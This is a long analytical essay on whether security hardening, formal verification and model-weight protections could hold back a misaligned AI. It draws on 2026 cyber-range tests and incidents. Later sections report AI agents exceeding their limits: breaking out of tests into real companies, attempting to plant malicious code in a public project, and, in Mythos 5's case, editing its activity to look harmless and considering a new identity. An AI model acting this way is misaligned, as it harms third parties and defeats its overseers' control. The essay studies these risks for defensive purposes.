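Rowhammer exploits that physics. Memory chips store bits as tiny electrical charges, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb neighboring rows enough to flip some of their bits. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to write. In 2014, researchers reported the effect in most of the memory modules they tested, and others soon used it to take control of a kernel. If a flipped bit lowered the stored total in the budget program, the program would approve too many machines even though its code was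 correct.

Side channels leak information without changing anything. The time a computation takes or the power it uses can depend on secret data, so an attacker who measures either may be able to work out the secret. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, used traces left by shortcuts that processors take to save time, and could expose data belonging to other programs.

Proofs can rule out some of these leaks if the specification covers them. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by AI, has proofs that each algorithm is correct and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The proofs use a model of each processor's instructions, so they would not rule out a leak that the model omits, such as one through power use.

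The guarantee also depends on correct configuration. If the person who enters the budget adds a zero by mistake, the program will enforce the wrong limit.

Finally, attackers can go around the verified part. If employees can also start machines on the cloud provider's own website, the budget program never receives those requests. Something similar happened with a compression library that ten AI agents built and verified in Lean, another language for formal proofs, as *log who watches the watchers* recounts. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a later test with Claude's help ran the library 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs in areas that the proofs did not cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the unverified supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The proofs did very well where they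 applied, and a good attacker would concentrate on the code they didn't cover.

### Darmani and the practitioner

Darmani argued that very secure systems are possible because every vulnerability comes from a coding mistake or a false assumption. The examples from 2022 included seL4, a sandbox called RockSalt and a verified hypervisor (a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine).

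Darmani also thought that compromising one program gives an attacker less and less. Even administrator rights may not give an attacker full control of a machine that runs SELinux, a set of rules in the Linux kernel that can restrict the administrator too.

The security veteran had several objections to this. SELinux is part of an enormous kernel, so one kernel flaw can let an attacker gain administrator rights and bypass SELinux at the same time. Many administrators switch SELinux off because they find it inconvenient. Most real networks also have configuration mistakes, such as a password in an unprotected file. Old devices may lack even basic separation between programs, and they often stop getting updates after a couple of years. The veteran expected that, with a basic foothold and weeks or months to work, they could take over almost any production machine, and thought that an up-to-date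 professional would be faster.

Much of this disagreement arises because Darmani was describing what engineers can build, while the veteran was describing what organisations run. Darmani agreed with most of the practical criticism in the thread.

A shared kernel is the most serious problem for layered defences, because a single flaw in it can defeat all six barriers. It is also the problem that verification addresses best, since an attacker can no longer count on finding such a flaw in a verified kernel. But most computers run Linux or Windows, and replacing those would mean replacing or adapting much of the software that runs on them.

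Misconfiguration is harder to deal with because a verified kernel will enforce bad permissions as reliably as good ones. The veteran expected that formal methods would not cover configuration at first. That was too pessimistic for some systems, since Amazon's cloud service already offered a tool that uses automated logic to find access rules that expose data to outsiders. But such a tool can only compare the rules with what someone has declared acceptable.

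Neither side had a remedy for old devices other than replacing them. How much these devices matter depends on the target. An insecure camera in a home has little compute to steal, but the same camera inside a bank could give an attacker a way into the bank's network.

### Why so little software is verified

Several people in the discussion thought the main obstacle was economic. Buyers can't tell how secure a product is. The veteran said that a customer comparing two products will find that both claim to lead the field, and perhaps that both have certificates from auditors the customer knows nothing about. Few buyers will pay much more for a product that may or may not be safer.

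The costs also come early. The veteran imagined two companies developing the same product. The one that takes security seriously needs at least twice the time and money. By the time it has anything to sell, its competitor may be on version two and have most of the customers, who then expect the secure product to be compatible with the insecure one. The savings from fewer bugs come years later, if the company survives that long. The competitor's customers and others bear much of the damage from its insecure software.

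Another respondent estimated that verifying all software would cost trillions of dollars a year, while software failures cost perhaps tens of billions. The estimate assumes that verified software takes 5 to 10 times as long to write as ordinary software and that the world has about 30 million developers.

The factor of 5 to 10 looks reasonable for its time. seL4 took about 22 person-years in all, 11 times the effort of the programming alone, though proving a kernel's full functional correctness is demanding. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a language designed for verification, gives a similar ratio for CompCert, a verified compiler. CompCert's proofs have 8 times as many lines as the compiler itself.

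The comparison with losses is weaker. It sets the cost of verifying all software against the losses of a typical year, but the case for hardening against a misaligned AI rests on a possible catastrophe that those losses don't include. It also treats all software alike, although protecting the computers that hold model weights doesn't require verifying video games.

### How far AI-written proofs change the estimate

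One participant in the 2022 discussion predicted that AI coding assistants would eventually write proofs along with the code, and by late 2026 they were doing so. The work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks, according to Anthropic. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind verified part of the software behind the messaging app Signal that same autumn. DeepMind's agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled code of Signal's main library. The proofs show, for example, that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

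The Signal verification goes further than the proofs about the 123 libraries because it covers specific security promises as well as the absence of crashes, and it applies to unmodified code that people use. It took four weeks, according to Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. When they tried the method on older versions of Signal with known flaws, it correctly failed to produce a proof and identified the flaws. This is good evidence that the specification isn't so weak that any program would meet it.

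The proofs still leave out a lot. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation among the parts they don't cover. Like other proofs about encryption, the proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

Proofs are also starting to cover common processors instead of only rare ones. DeepMind's proofs are about Arm processors, which most phones use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what is probably the first published proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, the processor type in most servers and many personal computers.

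AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, so the estimate of 5 to 10 times is out of date for that part. People still have to decide what to prove. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust, and human experts reviewed every specification of Signal's security goals. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof, so readers have far less to check than the full proofs, but they still have a lot to read carefully.

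AI is less reliable at writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on matching the actual code. One model, asked to describe a particular program, largely reproduced the general description from a well-known paper. In another study, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they should. Having a second AI review the specifications helps only partly, since AI judges in a further study missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

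Faster proofs may not make verified software more competitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product takes one month to program, two to specify and eight to prove correct. The verified product takes eleven months, 11 times as long as the ordinary one. If AI reduces the proof time to almost nothing, the verified product takes only 3 times as long. But if AI also reduces programming to three days, the verified product takes about 21 times as long as the ordinary one, even though it is finished in about two months. A competitor could release many versions in that time. Verification would then be feasible for anyone who wants it, but still unattractive to companies in a hurry.

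Proofs could in principle help buyers see how secure a system is, since anyone can run a proof checker. The veteran agreed, but doubted that the average buyer would understand what had been proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream and is very optimistic about it. But Keles still feels little confidence on hearing that someone has verified a system, because people mean so many different things by "verified".

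These economics favour defending a few critical components against a misaligned AI. A government or cloud provider could pay for a careful specification of a kernel, hypervisor or login system, and millions of machines could then use it. The same approach would do little for the thousands of programs that small companies write for themselves, or for devices that nobody updates.

### Security levels for model weights

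RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the most detailed plan for hardening a single kind of site, one that stores the weights of AI models. It lists 38 ways someone might steal the weights and defines five security levels. Each level describes a site that can probably stop most operations by a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, up to $1,000 |
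| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion |

The measures are mostly stricter forms of the ones described above. Developers should keep the weights on a few well-controlled systems, give very few people access to them, and make every program that reads them as simple as possible. The highest level calls for strict physical isolation and for hardware that did not exist when RAND wrote the report. RAND expected reaching it to take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

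In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections that come close to level 3. They are meant to stop criminals and most other attackers outside governments. They are not meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, though RAND would count some of those insiders at level 3.

Developers publish too little for outsiders to place them on the scale with confidence, but events in 2026 suggest they were still some way below the top. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was probably less well protected than the servers that hold the weights, so that incident is only indirect evidence. METR's judgment about small rogue deployments is more worrying because it concerns the developers' internal systems in general.

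RAND's scale also fits a misaligned AI badly. It measures attackers by people and money, and an AI that can run a thousand copies of itself might supply the labour of a level 5 operation for much less than a billion dollars. The AI would also start inside the defences, since it already runs on the servers they protect.

At least one security measure can constrain both a spy and the model itself. Anthropic's protections include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second, but about three months at a megabit per second, and whoever is copying the weights would have to go unnoticed all that time. However, the limit can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. It also restricts only copying, so it doesn't stop an AI from pursuing its own aims on the developer's servers, where it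 has no need to move the file.

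## How AI attackers have fared against defended systems

One way to test premise 3 is to give AI models a network to attack and see how far they get. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders. In 2026, models under test also broke into several real organisations, though nobody intended them to. These break-ins were less controlled than the range tests, but they involved networks in real use.

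### Ranges with weak defences

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company's network. The goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, include exploring the network, stealing logins and moving from one machine to the next. The AI starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish.

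In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so it might have succeeded more often with a higher one.

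AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance, since two models that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

If the improvement is real, it could come from a small gain in skill at each step, because such gains compound over a long chain. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of passing each one to complete the whole chain in 30% of attempts, and a 98.4% chance to complete it in 60%. The steps are probably not equally hard, though. A model with a 96.3% chance at every step would complete about 18 steps on average. The first version averaged 22, which suggests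 that the hardest steps come late in the chain.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

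Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so d in the earlier calculation was zero. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

AISI has also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model at hacking even when it was new. Freely available models may therefore be able to break into a network less than a year after the best models can, although AISI treats this comparison as weak evidence because it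 has so few ranges.

By spring 2026, AISI was running out of tests that the best models could fail. One of its measures is how long an expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. As a result, AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

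### A hardened range

Zero Energy, the range AISI reported on in December 2026, was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately built in for models to find.

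*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a defended network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs software that looks for malicious activity and blocks it. The AI starts on a computer connected to the network, but it has no login for the network. Its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section.

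AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of the twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

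Besides trying known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It matters for hardening because blocking every published technique may not stop an attacker that can invent new ones.

### What Zero Energy left out

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the developers' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. This limitation is minor when considering a misaligned AI, because such safeguards mostly stop customers from misusing a model and might not apply to an AI that its developer runs internally.

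A bigger problem is that no person or AI was watching the network or responding to alerts, though software on each machine could block an attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with current updates and a competent security team would have been harder to attack.

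Other differences probably made the range harder to attack than most real networks. It was small, with no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten machines and old software that companies accumulate. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and it isn't clear whether those would have helped the attacker or the defender.

Finally, the models had a better starting position than AISI intended. A router configuration error let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded without the error.

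However, this error is also evidence that networks are hard to secure in practice. The security veteran in the 2022 LessWrong discussion said that most real networks contain configuration mistakes, and here specialists made one in a small network they had spent months securing. Most companies have less expertise and many more machines to configure.

### What the result does to premise 3

Premise 3 is that hardening can make break-ins fail or cost much more. Zero Energy's defences did neither against the two Astra models. RAND's lowest security level for model weights is meant to stop an amateur with up to $1,000, and the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, about a sixth of that. The comparison is rough, because RAND also considers an attacker's skill and Zero Energy was not designed to protect weights. At $168 each, attacking a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000,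 which an AI might recover from a small fraction of its victims.

The defences completely stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, though it had help there from a more advanced prototype. The same defences were completely ineffective against GPT-5.6 Sol's successors.

This all-or-nothing pattern resembles the one in METR's repeated runs, where an agent usually succeeded every time or failed every time. Perhaps a network either contains a route that a given model can find or it doesn't. If so, each new model may suddenly succeed where earlier ones failed. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is high, since a rate of 80% would produce that result only about 7% of the time. They are much weaker evidence of its success rate on other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

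*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, is more reassuring. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that its attacks failed against fully hardened ones. The two results are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, which is plausible given Zero Energy's missing updates and router error. In that case, the best defences could still stop GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, but good security practice with a few gaps could not.

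Irregular's scores also show that skills improved unevenly. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

A defender who watches the network might therefore do much better than Zero Energy's unattended defences. The figures below assume that defenders have a fixed chance each hour of noticing and ending an attack. The detection rates are invented, but the durations come from AISI's runs.

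| Length of the attack | Finishes in time if detection is 5% an hour | Finishes in time if detection is 20% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra, median) | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | 45% | 3% |
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest) | 76% | 31% |

With good detection, a median run by either model would almost always fail. But at a 5% chance of detection per hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish before being detected about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, simply because it works faster. A real attacker would also adapt, and could do most of its noisy exploration on its own copy of the same software or wait until staff had gone home. Detection doesn't guarantee containment either. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defender noticed an attack early but saved no machines.

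Zero Energy also did not test formal verification, because it used ordinary Windows machines, which have no verified kernel. For premise 3, the result suggests that well-configured ordinary networks are vulnerable when nobody monitors them. It does not show how the same models would do against verified components, or against defenders who respond within an hour.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support this. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second criterion, but it is a single simulated network, so success there can't show that a model meets the first.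 A model could meet the second criterion and still fail against most banks or cloud providers.

### From breaking in to spreading

A misaligned AI that wanted more compute would also have to run copies of itself on the machines it captured. Palisade Research studied this kind of self-replication in 2026, using deliberately vulnerable target machines. The study therefore helps show whether an AI can combine the necessary steps, but it provides little evidence about whether a defended machine would stop it. In this respect it resembles The Last Ones more than Zero Energy.

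How much hardening could slow this spread depends partly on the AI. An open-weight model can download its own weights from a public website, but a proprietary model would first have to copy its weights, a very large file, out of its developer's servers, where limits on outgoing data could delay it for months. Both would then need machines with enough suitable chips. The freight company's web server almost certainly couldn't run a leading model, but its cloud account might be able to rent machines that could. Cloud accounts and data centres are therefore much more useful to an AI trying to replicate than most of the computers it could break into.

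### Models that reached real organisations

The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, Anthropic later compared this with its own incidents and said that OpenAI's models had used a zero-day to get out of their test environment. Elsewhere, Mousicos writes that the zero-day was in Hugging Face's systems, so it is less clear how the models got into those.

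Hugging Face reported an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days. The agent worked from short-lived sandboxes and controlled the operation through ordinary public web services, which would have made it hard to stop by blocking a particular machine or an obviously malicious website. Hugging Face's staff eventually detected the intrusion and shut the agent out.

The case prompted Anthropic to search its records for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic found that Claude models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. Someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open in tests involving Irregular, so the models did not need a zero-day to get out. Anthropic's monitoring had not caught the break-ins at the time.

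Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, also during a test run by Irregular. The model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but that company had the same name as a real one, and the test had unintended internet access. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords. In the other two cases, it found login details in a public code repository and used them to reach protected systems. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

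Google confirmed the break-ins in September. Its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said Google had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes to the testing process. Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI developers in late July, about two months after the break-ins. It also said the same problems had led to similar incidents with other developers' models.

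Meta's models also reached real systems during security tests, in a case Sabin describes as similar to the others. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from the four companies mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This claim covers the cases as a group, so it does not establish which weakness let Meta's models in or what stopped them.

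AISI had its own incident in July while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused the change. Someone else who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

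One agent in AISI's tests also left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This is a small example of how one attempt can help another, whereas the earlier calculation treats repeated attempts as separate. A copy of an AI that finds a way past a barrier may be able to leave the solution for the other copies.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

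Hardening with existing technology would probably have constrained the attacks on Google's three victims. At one company, a limit on failed logins would have made password guessing very slow, and a second login factor could have made a guessed password useless. The other two companies could have scanned public repositories for their own credentials and replaced any that had leaked. If they had missed one, least privilege would have limited the damage.

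If most of the other break-ins really relied on basic methods, the same measures would probably have stopped many of them. Anthropic's and Google's incidents would not have happened if the testers had checked that the test environments were cut off from the internet.

OpenAI's break-out is harder to blame on poor basic security, because it relied on a zero-day. A second barrier that did not depend on the flawed software might have stopped it, as might monitoring that ended the test as soon as unexpected traffic appeared. Both are standard measures too, but they take more work than replacing a leaked password.

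In AISI's case, people stopped the worst attempts. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It paused its riskiest tests afterwards and had resumed most of them by October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

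One reason not to conclude that basic security would generally stop such models is that a model that finds a working password in public doesn't need a cleverer method. Its use of the password doesn't show that it would have failed without one. Gemini might have given up or looked for a software flaw. The Zero Energy results suggest that later models, at least, could often have found another way in.

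The other is that the known cases are only those that someone discovered. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old records, and Irregular told developers about Gemini's case and others months after they happened. AISI is now auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. If quieter intrusions are less likely to be discovered, the known cases will make AI attackers look cruder than they are.

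### Were these models misaligned?

These models were all working on tests people had given them. As far as the companies' accounts show, none was trying to acquire money or compute for itself or to avoid being shut down. They pursued a goal their developers had intended, sometimes by means the developers would have rejected. A misaligned AI in the sense used here would have a goal of its own, so these incidents are not direct examples of one.

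They also differ from one another. Gemini seems to have been confused about which company it was attacking, and it stopped once it understood. The attack was closer to an accident than to misalignment, and Gemini's decision to stop is mildly encouraging.

Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test is more troubling. When people challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it hadn't been told to leave real people alone either. A misconfigured prompt had also led agents in some runs to believe the task could not be solved within its intended limits. That doesn't fully explain this behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

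AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. This matters because an agent that believes it is playing a hacking game with fictional victims may behave quite differently when it knows it could hurt someone. If the agent knew and went ahead anyway, it was ignoring limits that most people would consider obvious. In October, AISI (2026) followed up with an investigation of how alignment failures contributed to the incident, and counted a failure to respect limits among them.

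The incidents support the case for hardening mainly by showing the opportunities a misaligned AI could have. Skilled organisations repeatedly and wrongly believed that they had confined a model or knew what it was doing. The models then damaged other people's security without a motive to seek power. An AI with such a motive could have used the same openings. METR found that developers' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, so this worry is more than hypothetical. Such an AI would presumably also have taken more care to hide than a model that was just trying to finish a test.

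### What attackers with AI do in practice

Outside tests, people have been behind the AI attacks seen so far. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software, originally built for authorised security testing, that lets an AI agent carry out much of an intrusion. They combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such package, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

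*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capabilities a typical attacker would have lacked. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, and it searches more thoroughly, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found within minutes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

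Three weeks earlier, officials said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is compatible with the later report, because AI-assisted attacks can become much more common while exploiting only a small share of the vulnerabilities AI has uncovered. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expected exploitation to catch up. He attributed the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, not to new methods of attack.

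The NCSC's observations support premise 3 more than Zero Energy does, but they concern weaker attackers. Cheap open models lag behind the leading ones, and criminals who use them can make money from badly defended victims without developing anything new. The NCSC can also describe only the attacks that someone noticed, so its observations overrepresent noisy ones. Its assessment became more urgent after the Zero Energy results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

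A misaligned AI at a leading developer would be more like the Astra models in Zero Energy than the tools criminals were using in November. Fixing familiar weaknesses would still make its work harder, because it would have to spend hours on a network that it could otherwise have entered with a leaked password. Anyone monitoring the network might notice it during those hours.

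## Whether a superhuman attacker defeats any defence

The defences that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in every run of Zero Energy failed against both of its successors. Some people expect every defence to fail as attackers improve. If they are right, Premise 3 is false no matter how much anyone spends on hardening. The security veteran in the 2022 LessWrong discussion and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have both argued for versions of this view.

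The view combines four claims about a superhuman attacker:

1. It finds flaws that people miss.
2. It acts faster than people can respond.
3. It can choose the weakest of very many targets.
4. It finds kinds of attack that nobody modelled.

The veteran relied on the first three and thought an AI slightly better than people would be enough. The veteran pointed out that ordinary people break into things all the time, so an AI with only human skill but much greater speed would probably succeed too. Yudkowsky puts more weight on attacks that nobody modelled, which require a much stronger AI.

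### What a cleverer attacker cannot change

Someone who plays noughts and crosses without mistakes never loses, even to a superintelligence. Some security works the same way. For example, a valid proof that a program stays within its budget holds no matter who sends the requests. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter that the enemy has the higher IQ. Some readers concluded that critical systems should be simple enough to prove secure, because somebody will eventually connect a hostile AI to the internet.

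Encryption keys give a similar guarantee. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries 10^18 keys every second needs 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try them all. This is about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the attacker finds the key halfway through, after about 5 × 10^12 years.

More hardware doesn't help much either. The Bitcoin network, which does a similar brute-force calculation, makes roughly 10^21 attempts a second. At that rate the search would take about 10 billion years. A quantum computer could in theory find the key in about 2^64 steps, but it would have to do them one after another, which would take about half a million years at a million steps a second. A 256-bit key would make the search infeasible again. If the key is random, no guess is better than any other, so intelligence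 gives no advantage in finding it.

However, an attacker rarely has to guess a random key. The key may not be random. In 2006, a change to Debian, a widely used version of Linux, left its key generator with only 32,768 possible results for each kind of key. The keys were still the normal length, and nobody reported the problem for almost two years. The attacker may also take over a computer that holds the key and read it. Proofs about software leave the same kinds of gap, since an attacker can go around the verified part or, as with Rowhammer, violate an assumption about the hardware.

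The cipher may also have a mathematical shortcut that lets an attacker break it. Only a few ciphers provably have none. One is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Every message of that length is then equally consistent with the scrambled text, so intercepting it reveals nothing except the length. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and no later discovery can undo it. But the two sides must share as much key in advance as they will ever send, which a web browser and a shop that have never communicated before can't do. The guarantee also depends on people never reusing a key. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

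### Finding flaws that people miss

The veteran thought that defenders would gain little against a superhuman attacker until they got very close to perfection. To see why, suppose a system has m flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in, and the attacker finds each with probability f. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^m. The values of f below are invented.

| Flaws left (m) | Attacker who finds each with a 1% chance | Attacker who finds each with a 50% chance |
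|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Removing 90 of the 100 flaws protects the system well against the weaker attacker but does almost nothing against the stronger one, for whom most of the benefit comes from removing the last few. This favours small systems such as seL4, because engineers can hope to remove every flaw of a given kind from them but not from a system the size of Linux.

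The table is too pessimistic where an attack needs several flaws in a row. If an intruder had to get through six separate components, each with one flaw, the stronger attacker would succeed only 1.6% of the time. The veteran answered that the components usually share a kernel, and that kernel zero-days always exist. Whether a superhuman attacker defeats any defence therefore depends on how the system is built. It is probably already true of ordinary networks, but even a superhuman attacker can't find flaws in a system that has none.

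### Cryptography as a test

Cryptography is a hard test for an AI attacker because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break the main schemes. If an AI found a flaw in the mathematics of one, careless configuration couldn't explain the AI's success.

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without having shared one before. It relies on problems that are easy in one direction and seem hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product, or proved that no such way exists. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, which remains an open question. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) described the assumption that these problems are hard as shaky and warned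 that AI mathematics might break it.

By then an AI had already broken a newer scheme. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which show who issued a file or message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). Working largely on its own, Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours. This cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

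HAWK was still only a candidate, and people break candidates too. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, another candidate in a NIST process, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, though its underlying idea had seemed sound for more than a decade. The July work did much less damage to AES, the standard cipher that encrypts most data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the new attack reaches only seven of them and still needs an impractical amount of data. The figure of 10^13 years in the key example therefore still holds.

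### The lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An internal version of Claude found the results. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. NIST based its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. Those standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes the schemes more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit.

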